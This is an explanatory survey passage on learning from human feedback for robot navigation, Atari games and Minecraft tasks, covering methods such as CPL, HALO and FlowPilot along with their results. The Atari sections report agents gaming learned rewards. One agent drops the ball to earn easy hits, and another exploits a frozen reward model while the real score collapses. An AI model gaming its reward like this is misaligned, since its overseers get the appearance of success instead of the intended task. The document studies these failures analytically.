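In an example with α at 1, a person chooses between two clips of two steps each. In the chosen clip, the policy gives the first recorded action, waiting, a probability of 0.1 and the second a probability of 0.5. In the rejected clip, it gives the first action, rolling, 0.6 and the second 0.5. The predicted probability of the person's choice is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30), or 0.14, and the loss is 1.95. The second steps cancel out because their probabilities are equal, which leaves exactly the loss that Wang and colleagues used for a single takeover on their river drone. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO, a method for tuning language models, is also a one-step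 case.

CPL depends on people judging by regret. Suppose one clip shows a robot that starts a metre from the customer and wanders before arriving, while another shows a robot driving perfectly from a block away. Someone who judges by total reward would choose the first clip because only that clip includes the delivery, and CPL would then make wandering more probable. A reward model trained on the same choice could learn that arriving is good.

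Hejna and colleagues prove that, if people do judge by regret, the method finds the best policy given unlimited comparisons. It also avoids the unknown offset that affects reward models, because training can't add a constant to every action's probability when the probabilities must sum to 1.

With limited data, it shares the weakness of the takeover loss: the policy can put most of its probability on an action that appears in neither clip. Hejna and colleagues counter this by multiplying the rejected clip's sum by a number between 0 and 1. If one policy gives the chosen and rejected actions probabilities of 0.5 each, and another gives them 0.1 each and puts the remaining 0.8 on an unrecorded action, the original loss is 0.69 for both. With a multiplier of 0.5, the loss is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second, so training favours the recorded actions.

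### How it compares with learning a reward

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks with a simulated robot arm, such as pressing a button and picking an object out of a bin. The data came from policies that succeeded about half the time. The main baseline, P-IQL, learned a reward model from the same comparisons and then trained a policy on it with an offline reinforcement learning algorithm.

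When the policies received the positions of the arm and objects as input, CPL did better than P-IQL on five of the six tasks with 10,000 comparisons of 20,000 clips. With camera images, the two methods performed about equally on most tasks. CPL trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and had 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million. It also beat behavioural cloning on the best recordings, so it was doing more than copying good runs. PPO with a KL penalty did not consistently beat CPL, even with 3.84 million extra steps of practice.

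The synthetic teacher judged clips by regret, as CPL assumes. Hejna and colleagues argue that this should have helped P-IQL too, because a learned advantage is an easy reward to train on. The number of comparisons is a bigger concern. A person would need 8 to 14 hours to make 10,000 comparisons at three to five seconds each. CPL's lead was larger on a denser dataset, in which the teacher compared every pair among 2,500 clips. Even a perfectly consistent person would need about 25,000 well-chosen comparisons to rank that many clips.

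Hejna and colleagues also used real human answers, between 100 and 500 for each of four datasets of simulated walking and hopping. That was too few for CPL alone, so they first trained a model to predict which of two whole clips a person would prefer, and used its predictions as additional comparisons. On one hopping dataset CPL scored 109 and P-IQL 89, but on one walking dataset CPL scored 48 and P-IQL 72. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the answers for that walking dataset did not follow the regret model because they all came from one person following rules planned in advance.

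Robotics researchers have continued to look for ways to avoid using a reward model. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) argues that reward modelling and reinforcement learning make the usual method hard to scale up on robots. One alternative it describes, KTO, needs only a good-or-bad label for each recording, so nobody has to compare clips in pairs. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) applied CPL's loss to simulated robot arms and a real one, with an AI model supplying the comparisons. Leaving out the pairs that the model labelled equal often improved the results.

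### Newer tests of both routes

Two recent studies found problems with CPL and tested remedies. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that methods without a reward model struggle when comparisons are scarce. Hejna and colleagues' human experiment, which needed a preference model, is consistent with this. But Taranovic and colleagues also argue that the usual reward-model approach is flawed, because people's answers determine a clip's total score but barely constrain the scores of individual steps, which reinforcement learning uses.

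Their method learns an advantage function from the comparisons but uses only its total for each clip. It then clones the recorded actions, giving every step in a clip the weight

exp(A(clip) / λ).

With λ at 1, the steps of a clip whose rewards total 1 count 7.4 times as much as those of a clip whose rewards total −1. A very large λ makes the weights nearly equal, so the policy copies bad clips along with good ones. A very small λ bases the policy on a few clips, which is risky if their totals are wrong. Taranovic and colleagues therefore set λ from the number of clips that should effectively count. Because all steps in a clip get the same weight, the policy also copies a good clip's occasional mistakes, which only other clips can dilute.

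They report that this consistently outperformed existing methods on simulated arm and walking tasks. As in most of these experiments, the comparisons came from a program with access to the true reward or something equivalent. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem with demonstrations. It weights each step in a compared clip by how closely the step resembles something the expert did. On simulated manipulation tasks, this beat earlier methods that combine demonstrations with comparisons, but it requires demonstrations of the task.

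Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, object that CPL treats every clip as if the best possible policy had produced it. Suppose an old version of a delivery robot always gets stuck on a narrow sidewalk, so it should take a detour, while a newer version handles the sidewalk well and should go straight. Comparisons of clips from both versions will seem to contradict each other. An algorithm that doesn't account for the two versions has to treat the contradiction as random, and it may learn the wrong route.

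Cho and colleagues' method records which policy produced each clip and accounts for that policy's shortcomings when it calculates regret. They report significant improvements on simulated arm tasks with fixed datasets, some built from a single policy and others from a mixture, and say that the method also works online. Recording the policy takes no extra time if the robot's software logs its version number, but without that number it may be impossible to tell later which policy produced a clip.

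## Systems and results in robot navigation

People watching a robot move among pedestrians mostly judge how much clearance it keeps, whether it yields, how smoothly it drives and whether it stays on the walkway. These criteria overlap. For example, a robot that brakes hard only a metre from a pushchair has yielded, but the person pushing it may not feel that the robot did.

Engineers can use human feedback to tune the numerical settings of a classical planner, a hand-written program that chooses the robot's movements. They can also use it to train an end-to-end policy, a neural network that maps sensor data directly to movements. Tuning a planner takes much less data, but the robot can only learn behaviour that the planner's settings can produce.

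### Tuning a planner

The dynamic window approach (DWA), a well-known planner from 1997, samples combinations of speed and turning rate that the robot can reach and predicts where each would lead. It scores each predicted path on distance to obstacles, deviation from the planned route and progress towards the goal, then picks the combination with the best score.

As a simplified example, let the cost of a path be w divided by the clearance in metres, plus the length of any detour in metres. Driving straight past a pushchair leaves 0.5 metres of clearance, and a 1.5-metre detour leaves 1 metre. When w is 1, the straight path has a cost of 2 and the detour has a cost of 2.5, so the robot drives straight past. When w is 2, the costs are 4 and 3.5, so the robot takes the detour.

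An expert normally sets a navigation planner's parameters by trial and error for each new site, and settings that suit an open hall may fail in a narrow corridor. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *APPL*, trained a second program to choose the settings while the robot drives. At each step, this program takes the planner's current input and previous settings and outputs new settings, which the planner uses to compute a speed and a turning rate. The second program doesn't need access to the planner's internal workings, and the robot keeps its tested collision avoidance.

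APPL, short for adaptive planner parameter learning, can learn from a demonstration. A user steers the robot through the site, and the software splits the recording wherever the driving changes character. For each stretch, it searches for the settings θ that minimise

Σ ‖a − G_θ(x)‖,

where x is the planner's input, a is the user's command and G_θ(x) is the command that the planner would have given. This is behavioural cloning with a handful of planner settings in place of millions of network weights. The search took about eight hours on a laptop. A classifier then learns to recognise which stretch the robot is in, and it takes the most common answer over the last few moments so that the settings don't flicker.

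The version for takeovers works similarly, but the user steers only where the robot gets into trouble. In the version for ratings, the user doesn't steer but scores the robot as it drives, much as trainers do in TAMER, and the software learns to choose the settings with the highest expected score. In *APPLE*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) found that ratings could produce better navigation than the planner's default settings, both in simulation and on a physical robot. Ratings could even do better than demonstrations or takeovers, perhaps because a user can recognise good driving without being able to produce it.

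Xiao and colleagues also combined all three kinds of human input with reinforcement learning in simulation, over a series of deployments. The robot navigated better after each deployment, and both the human input and the simulated practice contributed to the improvement.

The planner limits what these methods can teach. DWA's cost function treats a woman with a pushchair and a parked scooter alike, as obstacles at a certain distance. Feedback can make the robot keep further away from both, but it can make the robot wait for the woman and pass the scooter only if the program that chooses the planner's settings can tell them apart.

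### Choosing the settings of a learned policy

A learned policy can also have adjustable settings, like Sony's game character with its 18 styles. Dance and Choi (2020) built such a policy for navigation at Naver Labs, the research arm of a South Korean internet company. The network takes seven settings as input. Four cap the robot's speed, turning rate and accelerations. The other three are parameters of the reward: the shortest acceptable time to a collision with a moving person or object, the penalty for going below it, and the penalty for an emergency stop.

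Reinforcement learning in a simulator trained the policy once, across the whole range of settings. Human comparisons were then needed only to find the best seven numbers, so the robot didn't have to be retrained between questions. Unlike a learned reward, the caps also guarantee that the robot never exceeds the chosen maximum speed, whatever the network outputs.

Dance and Choi applied the Bradley-Terry formula to scores for whole lists of settings instead of individual steps. A neural network estimated the scores and the uncertainty in its estimates. Each question paired a list that had a high estimated score with one that might be even better. Five people each answered 20 questions about a robot that delivers drinks in a café.

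The same five people then judged 30 pairs of videos and preferred the tuned robot in 28. That is far too many to be luck, but the comparison was weak because the other robot in each pair used random settings from a range an expert had proposed, rather than the settings the expert would have picked. The result also shows only that the robot suited the five people who had tuned it.

Users may differ in how they want a robot to behave, and the same user may want different behaviour in different rooms. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets people state these preferences in ordinary language. Its policy has four adjustable weights between 0 and 1, for efficiency, distance to objects, distance to people and speed.

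Three AI models set the weights. A vision-language model describes the camera image, including the room type, the lighting and any people or objects. A language model turns the user's wish into a written rule tied to that context, such as keeping well away from people in the kitchen, and stores it in a list that the user can read and edit. As the robot drives, another language model outputs the four weights based on the scene description and the rules.

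They tested this on a real robot in an office, a kitchen and a supermarket, with five runs for each wish. When the wish was to stay far from people, the robot's average distance from them rose from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in the office, from 1.42 to 2.01 in the kitchen and from 0.94 to 1.23 in the supermarket. Every run used the same policy, so the new weights caused the change. But the weights didn't act independently of each other. In the kitchen, when the wish was for efficiency, the robot took a route 9% shorter but drove at 0.09 metres per second instead of 0.24. Dividing the average lengths by the average speeds suggests that the trip took about 33 seconds instead of 14.

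Describing the scene took 9.6 seconds on average, and computing the weights took another 3.3. The policy keeps driving in the meantime, but at 0.2 metres per second the robot covers 2.6 metres before its weights reflect a new scene, and the test routes were only about three metres long. The method therefore suits lasting conditions, such as being in a kitchen, better than sudden events, such as a pedestrian stepping out of a doorway. Sethuraman and colleagues also warn that the weights can change unexpectedly if the vision model detects a person who isn't there or misses one who is.

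In one study, 24 participants rated the written rules highly, at 6.35 out of 7 for the better of two language models. However, they rated only the text and never saw the robot act on their wishes. The experiments show that the robot roughly follows the sentence it is given, but they do not show whether people like the result.

### Comparisons in simulated crowds

Feedback can also train the whole policy, as in the 2017 work on simulated robots and Atari games. Wang, Wang and Min (2022) applied this approach to robots in crowds in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*. Their method, FAPL, uses PEBBLE's exploration phase and its rescoring of stored steps.

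They added 500 demonstrations that they drove themselves with a keyboard. Ten students and professionals in robotics then made 1,500 comparisons of clips lasting about 15 seconds. The clips came from both the demonstrations and the robot's own runs, so the raters could mark down a clumsy demonstration.

In 500 simulated tests among 15 pedestrians, the robot spent 4.8% of the time within 0.3 metres of somebody, compared with 6.1% without the demonstrations and the exploration phase, and 25.1% for the best of three policies with a hand-written reward. The small difference shows what the demonstrations and exploration added. The large one cannot be attributed to comparisons alone, because the hand-written reward penalised only distances below 0.2 metres, while the tests counted any distance below 0.3 metres. Those policies also used different learning methods.

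Ten participants then walked around a real robot in 18 tests, without knowing which policy controlled it. Those who came close to it for more than two seconds rated FAPL as more comfortable and natural than the alternatives. One participant liked that the robot turned aside early to make room. Another said the robot trained with the hand-written reward made them nervous because it kept stopping suddenly. That reward covered only collisions, distance and arrival, so it had no term for early yielding or smoothness. Some of the stops may instead have come from a safety rule that halted the robot whenever the policy commanded a turn of more than 90 degrees.

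*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) tested whether written reasons make comparisons more useful. Two groups of 20 crowd workers watched clips of a simulated robot moving among three people in a corridor, and each group made 400 comparisons between clips. One group could also explain its choices. GPT-4, a language model, checked each explanation for praise or criticism of the robot's speed, its distance to people and its distance to the goal. If a worker praised the distance to people, the software found the part of the preferred clip where that distance was greatest and raised the reward there.

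The policy trained with reasons levelled off at a reward of just over 0.8, and the one trained on comparisons alone at about 0.6. Both groups started from the same clips and gave the same number of answers, so the reasons probably explain most of the gain. But writing reasons takes time, and a policy trained on comparisons alone might do as well if people spent that time making more comparisons. GPT-4 also misread some comments. Its labels matched a human labeller's on which feature a comment was about in 86% of cases and on whether the comment was positive in 77%. Holk and colleagues tested the policies only in simulation.

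*SPLC*, a method from July 2026, replaces the human judge with a written rule for comparing two clips. The rule ranks a clip without a collision above one with a collision. If the clips tie on collisions, it ranks the one in which the robot gets further towards its goal higher. The time spent too close to pedestrians affects only the strength of the label, not which clip is preferred. The clip with more progress normally gets a label of 0.7 and the other 0.3, but if the clip with more progress was also much riskier, its label can fall to 0.62.

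The rule therefore shares the flaw of the simple delivery reward: a robot that rolls past the pushchair beats one that waits.

The rule labelled 2,000 pairs of clips from a simulator with six pedestrians. Three offline reinforcement learning algorithms then each trained a policy using the resulting reward model. In 500 simulated tests, the policies reached the goal without a collision 94.6%, 95.4% and 90.6% of the time. With a reward model trained on human labels, the same algorithms had success rates of 93.2%, 82.6% and 62.2%. The gap is only seven tests out of 500 for the first algorithm, but it is large for the other two.

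However, arriving without a collision is nearly the same as the rule's own criterion, so the test favours the rule over human labellers, who may also have judged the robot's manners. No pedestrian rated the robots, and the physical test was a demonstration in which a small robot avoided five people. Since SPLC's labels come from evaluation criteria, its success is not evidence that human feedback works, and its lead over human labels is only weak evidence against human feedback.

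### Yes/no questions about recorded drives

Simulated pedestrians follow simple formulas, so other researchers use recordings of real robots. A common source is SCAND (Socially Compliant Navigation Dataset), a 2022 collection in which a person steered wheeled and legged robots around a university campus in Texas, indoors and outdoors. In *HALO*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 25 of its 139 scenes, which contain about 107,000 camera frames.

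SCAND's operators drove well, so the dataset contains few examples of what to avoid. Seneviratne and colleagues therefore added 116 recordings of their own. About 100 of these are short clips in which the robot would have collided with something or otherwise behaved unsafely if it had continued.

For each frame, annotators answered five yes/no questions: whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in danger or driving badly. They could carry their answers forward until something changed, such as a pedestrian coming into view. They therefore probably made far fewer than 107,000 separate judgements.

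The software used the answers to rank 25 possible actions, which combined five speeds with five turning rates. It started from a reference action with speed v* and turning rate ω*. This was usually what the operator had done, but if the annotator had flagged danger, it was a correction, typically slower and with a sharp turn. Every other action got a score proportional to

exp(−|v − v*| / τ_v) · exp(−|ω − ω*| / τ_ω),

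so actions similar to the reference ranked high. The annotator's answers set the two values of τ, which control how quickly the score falls. For an action 0.2 metres per second faster than the reference, the speed term is 0.82 with τ_v at 1 and 0.14 with τ_v at 0.1. Most of the ranking thus comes from the operator's driving and the assumption that similar actions are nearly as good. The annotators mainly adjusted it.

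The Bradley-Terry formula handles only two options at a time, and 25 actions make 300 pairs. HALO uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the formula to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best action from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If r₁ is the learned reward of the top action, r₂ that of the second, and n the number of actions, the ranking has the probability

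P = Π_j exp(r_j) / [exp(r_j) + exp(r_{j+1}) + … + exp(r_n)].

Suppose the robot can slow down, keep its speed or speed up, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Slowing down ranks first with probability 0.67, and keeping its speed then ranks second with probability 0.73. This ranking therefore has probability 0.67 · 0.73, or 0.49, while the reverse ranking has probability 0.02. Training minimises −log P, where P is the probability of the rankings that the software produced. With two actions, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

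The reward model takes a camera image and a possible action as input. It projects the action's path onto the image and gives more weight to what lies along that path. A pedestrian on the left therefore affects the reward for a left turn more than the reward for a right turn.

Seneviratne and colleagues used this reward model to train a policy with offline reinforcement learning, adding hand-written terms for reaching the goal. They also put it into a DWA planner, in place of the usual cost for being near obstacles. They ran each version ten times in each of three places: an outdoor crosswalk, a pavement in low light and a corridor with glass walls.

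The policy trained with HALO's reward succeeded in 25 of its 30 trials. A policy trained with the same learning algorithm on a hand-written reward succeeded in six, even though that reward could use lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The difference must come from the reward, but HALO's reward differs from the hand-written one in several ways. It uses camera images, draws on a large pretrained image network, and was learned from the operators' actions as well as the annotators' yes/no answers. Seneviratne and colleagues did not train a version without those answers, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the answers contributed.

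The learned reward had mixed effects on the planner. Successes fell from eight to seven at the crosswalk and from ten to seven in low light, but rose from zero to four in the glass corridor. The lidar had failed to detect the glass, which the learned reward could sometimes recognise from the camera image. Replacing distance measurements with a learned judgement seems to make the planner worse where the measurements are reliable. The obvious next test would be to use both.

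Each place had only ten trials, so some of these differences mean little. At the crosswalk, the main reported improvement of at least 33.3% over earlier camera-based navigation corresponds to eight successes instead of six. Seneviratne and colleagues also describe a serious weakness in which the robot sometimes steered around an obstacle, then turned back into it once it was out of the camera's view. The reward model scores one image at a time, so more feedback on single images would not give it memory of earlier ones.

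### Takeovers on the sidewalk

FlowPilot, the sidewalk system of He and colleagues, learned from both demonstrations and takeovers. Some of the team's comparisons help separate their effects.

The policy first scores a set of template paths, such as going straight or bearing left, which a clustering algorithm extracted from the human drives. It then refines the chosen template into a smooth path. Passing the parked scooter on the left and passing it on the right can have separate templates, so the policy avoids averaging the two. The network also limits how strongly the goal signal influences its choices. Without that limit, He and colleagues found, the network relied increasingly on the goal, which encouraged shortcuts at the expense of what the camera showed.

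FlowPilot was compared with seven other policies on recorded drives. All eight were retrained on the same data, so the differences must come from the policies' design. FlowPilot did best on three of the four measures, and on one of them its error was 21% smaller than that of the next-best policy. Driving by itself in a simulator, it completed 42% of its trips and 66% of the route on average. No human feedback was used in either test, so these results come from the design and the demonstrations. Additional training on recordings from other kinds of robots also improved navigation, and that gain comes from the data.

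The feedback amounted to about 13,000 frames, or 11 minutes at the main dataset's rate of 20 frames per second, compared with 300 hours of demonstrations. Operators supplied some of the corrections on a real robot, and a path-planning program supplied the rest in simulation.

The policy learns to choose between templates with essentially the same takeover loss used for the river drone, and a KL penalty keeps the scores near those of the original policy. To correct the path itself, He and colleagues trained the policy to reproduce the operator's path and drew the rejected path back towards its template. They avoided pushing the policy away from the rejected path because that could also spoil good paths close to it. A robot that swerved too sharply around a scooter can therefore still learn to pass on that side.

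On real sidewalks, the tuned policy had a 40.0% lower intervention rate than the original. Both policies have the same design and were trained on the same demonstrations, so the improvement comes from the tuning.

It is less clear what the robot learned. The tuning combined a preference between two actions with plain imitation of the corrections, and the 40.0% figure reflects their combined effect. He and colleagues also intended the tuning to adapt the policy to the individual robot. Cameras and mechanics vary slightly between robots, so a policy trained on a whole fleet can be imprecise on any one of them. A robot that has learned to steer its own wheels accurately needs fewer takeovers even if it is no more considerate. However, He and colleagues describe the tuned robot as more cautious and considerate, and in one of their examples it succeeds where the untuned robot collides.

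### Who judged what

Of these studies, only those of Naver Labs and FAPL had people rate how the finished robot drove. FlowPilot's takeovers also reflect human judgement, but the operator's rather than the pedestrian's. The remaining results mostly measure arrivals, distances or learned reward, which capture clearance much better than yielding or smoothness.

| Study | Who supplied the labels | How many | Test | Baseline | Result |
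|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, APPLE | Users | Live ratings | Simulation and real robot | Default planner settings | Better navigation |
| Dance and Choi | Five participants | 100 comparisons | Real robot, 30 pairs of videos | Random settings | Preferred in 28 pairs |
| Wang and colleagues, FAPL | Ten robotics students and professionals | 1,500 comparisons, plus 500 demonstrations | Simulation, 500 tests with 15 pedestrians | Best policy with a hand-written reward | Too close 4.8% of the time, against 25.1% |
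| Wang and colleagues, FAPL | As above | As above | Real robot, 18 tests with ten people | Same policy, and two-part ablation | Better ratings from people who came close |
| Holk and colleagues, PREDILECT | 20 crowd workers | 400 comparisons with optional reasons | Simulation | 400 comparisons without reasons | Reward of about 0.8, against 0.6 |
| Seneviratne and colleagues, HALO | Annotators | Yes/no answers covering about 107,000 frames | Real robot, 30 trials | Same algorithm with a hand-written reward | 25 successes, against 6 |
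| *SPLC* | Automatic rule | 2,000 comparisons | Simulation, 500 tests per algorithm | Reward learned from human labels | 90.6–95.4% success, against 62.2–93.2% |
| Sethuraman and colleagues | User's stated wish | One wish per condition | Real robot, five runs in each of three places | Same policy without the wish | 0.24–0.59 metres further from people |
| He and colleagues, FlowPilot | Operators and a planning program | About 13,000 frames | Real sidewalks | Same policy before tuning | Intervention rate 40.0% lower |

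## Methods and results in games with no usable score

In Atari games, researchers can hide the score during training and then use it to test the agent. Other game tasks, such as building a pretty waterfall in Minecraft, have no score, so people also have to judge the finished agent.

### Nine Atari games with the score blacked out

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) began with demonstrations to fix two weaknesses of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 system. An agent that starts by acting at random sees little of a difficult game, so its clips give people little to judge. People's comparisons of clips also convey only a few hundred bits of information per hour.

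The researchers covered the on-screen score with a black patch and hid the signals that marked a lost life or the end of a game.

1. An expert game tester plays each game for between 12 and 84 minutes.
2. The policy learns to imitate the recordings.
3. The policy plays, and an annotator compares 500 pairs of randomly chosen clips, each 1.7 seconds long.
4. The reward model learns from the comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
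5. The policy practises for 100,000 steps on the learned reward. The annotator then compares some of its new clips, the reward model learns from all the answers so far, and practice resumes.

The fifth step repeats 500 times, for a total of 50 million timesteps of practice and up to 6,800 comparisons. Answering all 6,800 takes about nine hours at 750 an hour. The comparisons cover less than 1% of the agent's experience.

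The policy estimates the future reward of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. An extra loss, applied only to the demonstrations, pushes the estimate for the expert's action above those for the alternatives by a fixed margin. The software scores stored experience with the latest reward model, much as PEBBLE later did.

In some runs, the software also added 1,000 comparisons automatically. It paired each of the first clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and marked the demonstration as better.

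In most runs, the annotator was a synthetic teacher that used the hidden score to choose its answers. The table shows the average game scores of agents trained with all 6,800 of these answers. Agents in the fourth column were also trained with the automatic comparisons, and those in the last column received the true score at every step.

| Game | Expert | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and true score |
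|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | No gain from more answers | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
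| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

### What demonstrations and comparisons each added

Without demonstrations, the agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Points are rare in both games, so most pairs of clips contain none and the teacher rates them equal. Demonstrations take the agent to parts of the game where clips differ enough to compare. In the games that needed demonstrations, a fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, was enough to improve results a lot. In Qbert, agents trained with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons outperformed agents trained with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

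Comparisons improved on pure imitation in most games. In their abstract, Ibarz and colleagues report an improvement in seven of the nine games, but in their results they report one in every game except Private Eye. In six games, even the smallest number of comparisons, 1,133, was enough for an improvement. In Private Eye, comparisons seriously hurt performance unless automatically generated comparisons were also used.

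Weak demonstrations hurt performance in some games. The tester drove rather poorly in Enduro, and agents that had to stay close to his demonstrations scored 1,200, compared with 1,600 for agents trained without them. Gradually removing the extra loss on the demonstrations helped in Enduro but lowered scores in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent depended on the demonstrations. In Breakout, good players tunnel through the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it. The tester never did this, and automatic comparisons that treated his clips as better made the agent worse.

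Ibarz and colleagues describe their agents as superhuman in Pong and Enduro. Their human demonstrator lost at Pong by an average of eight points, so this is a low standard. The result still confirms that comparisons can take an agent past its demonstrator, which imitation alone could not have done.

The agent played Seaquest badly under every setup. The player steers a submarine that has to surface for air, which the agent never learned to do. The penalty for running out of air and ending the game was small, and staying underwater left more time to shoot enemies. Rescuing divers is worth far more than shooting, but a comparison doesn't show how much more.

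### Annotators who tried to help

Contractors then replaced the synthetic teacher. Their answers produced a better agent in Beamrider, similar agents in most other games, and clearly worse agents in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

Careless mistakes by the contractors explain only a little of this. They gave the wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time, but when Ibarz and colleagues made the synthetic teacher err at similar rates, the errors did much harm only in Montezuma's Revenge.

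The larger problem was that the contractors tried to steer the agent, although they were instructed to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. In Pong and Breakout they favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball, whether or not it scored. The agent learned that it could sometimes drop the ball on purpose and get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they gave lower ratings to clips in which the agent died, although the game's score ignores deaths, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This trapped the agent in what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where it repeated a fruitless movement to collect the reward for it.

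Not all of this seems to be human error. Someone who penalizes the agent for dying has a reasonable view of how to play, and the experimenters chose the score as the standard. But in Pong, the contractors' hints led to an agent that misses the ball, which nobody wanted.

The synthetic teacher answered after every round of practice, while the contractors answered about every six hours, or once every 12 rounds. This delay may explain some of the contractors' disadvantage. Each human result also comes from a single run.

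### Training a second agent on a finished reward model

The endless Pong rallies in Christiano and colleagues' work came from a reward model trained only on comparisons collected at the start of training. Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a reward model that has been corrected throughout a successful run is safe to reuse. For each game, they took the reward model from their best run, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

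The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still being trained, although having a good reward from the first step should have made learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The learned reward rose during training while the game score collapsed, a clear case of reward hacking.

The frozen reward model had presumably received corrections only along the first agent's path. A second agent, starting from different random weights, takes a different path and encounters errors that nobody has corrected. An agent can also exploit errors in the timing of rewards. The learned rewards matched the true ones fairly well over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25. If the model gives reward slightly before the agent reaches a key, for example, the agent could earn more by hovering beside the key than by taking it.

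Online feedback tends to correct the same kind of exploit, because once the agent repeats it often enough, it appears in the clips and the annotator marks it down. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary dips in score during ordinary training, especially when the data contained wrong answers, but found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. This is the study's most important result for anyone who wants to publish a reward model or reuse an old one on a new robot.

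### Minecraft tasks that only people can judge

The MineRL BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) competitions of 2021 and 2022 set agents four Minecraft tasks without a score. The tasks were to find a cave, build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen up two animals of the same kind beside a village house, and build a house in the style of a village without harming it.

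Teams could train their agents in any way they liked. The organisers provided recordings of people doing the tasks. They then retrained the leading entries, with a total limit of four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback for the four tasks. Human judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and picked the better one. The organisers turned these choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking players from match results, and normalised them so that zero is about average for a task.

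*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that none of the top teams in the first year used online human feedback. The winning team, KAIROS, wrote a program that switched between scripted subtasks and a navigation policy cloned from the recordings. The program identified what was in view using a network trained on about 82,000 hand-labelled images.

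The third-placed team, NotYourRL, built on the Atari method of Ibarz and colleagues but ran out of time to collect human comparisons of clips. It generated comparisons by rule instead, ranking human clips above the agent's, the agent's above random ones, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model learned to predict these comparisons with over 80% accuracy on every task. Training the agent with this model brought no visible improvement, so the team dropped it and submitted only the imitation policy.

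A network can easily reach high accuracy when one clip shows a person and the other shows a bot that bumps into trees, because it can tell them apart without learning anything about waterfalls. In Enduro, by contrast, the agent drove well even though the reward model fitted its comparisons worse than in any other Atari game. The model missed many one-point differences, but it had learned that crashes are bad.

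For 2022, the organisers also handed out the VPT models, so every team could start with an agent that already knew how to move around in Minecraft. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, give the results. These are the average ratings over the four tasks:

| Entry | Approach | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | Played the tasks themselves | 2.43 and 2.17 |
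| GoUp (first) | Scripts, image detectors and a VPT policy | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | Copies actions from the most similar recorded situation | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | Improved behavioural cloning | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | Behavioural cloning | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation and human comparisons | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation and human comparisons | −0.38 |
| Random agent | Random actions | −1.35 |

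(The accompanying text gives GoUp an overall score of 2.09, which is neither the average nor the sum of its four ratings in the leaderboard.)

GoUp used the structure shared by all four tasks: walk around, find the right spot, then do the job. It used a VPT policy to walk around and detectors trained on about 26,000 hand-labelled images to find caves, animals, flat ground and mountaintops. In the house-building task, scripts then placed pillars, walls and doors in a fixed order.

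### Do the BASALT results count against comparisons?

Two entries built on comparisons performed about as well as plain behavioral cloning. The small gap between them and this baseline is not meaningful, because judges called between 28% and 44% of the matches a draw, depending on the task. Still, there is no sign that the entries improved on cloning. A third team had abandoned its reward model the year before.

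KAIROS won the competition in 2021 with scripts and a state machine. In 2022 it switched to learning from comparisons, because that was the purpose of the competition, and finished ninth among the 11 entries listed above the reference players. Its earlier win makes lack of skill an unlikely explanation for the low placing. KABasalt spent much of its effort getting VPT to work with standard reinforcement learning software. The judges gave both teams research prizes for their ideas.

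The limits on feedback and computing time also favoured scripts. Ten hours of feedback over four tasks left two and a half hours for each, enough for about 1,900 comparisons at the Atari rate. Ibarz and colleagues had beaten imitation in most games with fewer comparisons, but a clip of 1.7 seconds can't show whether a house suits its village, and longer clips take longer to judge. Computing time looks like the tighter limit. All four tasks had to share four days on a single graphics card, already an old model by then. Fitting the 50 million steps of an Atari run into one day would have meant running Minecraft about 29 times faster than normal, with a large network choosing every action.

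GoUp also used plenty of human input. Its annotators labeled what was in pictures, which is quick to ask for and easy to learn from, and its programmers supplied the rest of the knowledge as code. This approach works when someone can break the task into steps. The judges' more detailed answers, published in *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), show its limits. GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as reliably as people did, but it was much worse than people at choosing a good location and taking a good picture. Those skills depend on taste, which comparisons are supposed to teach.

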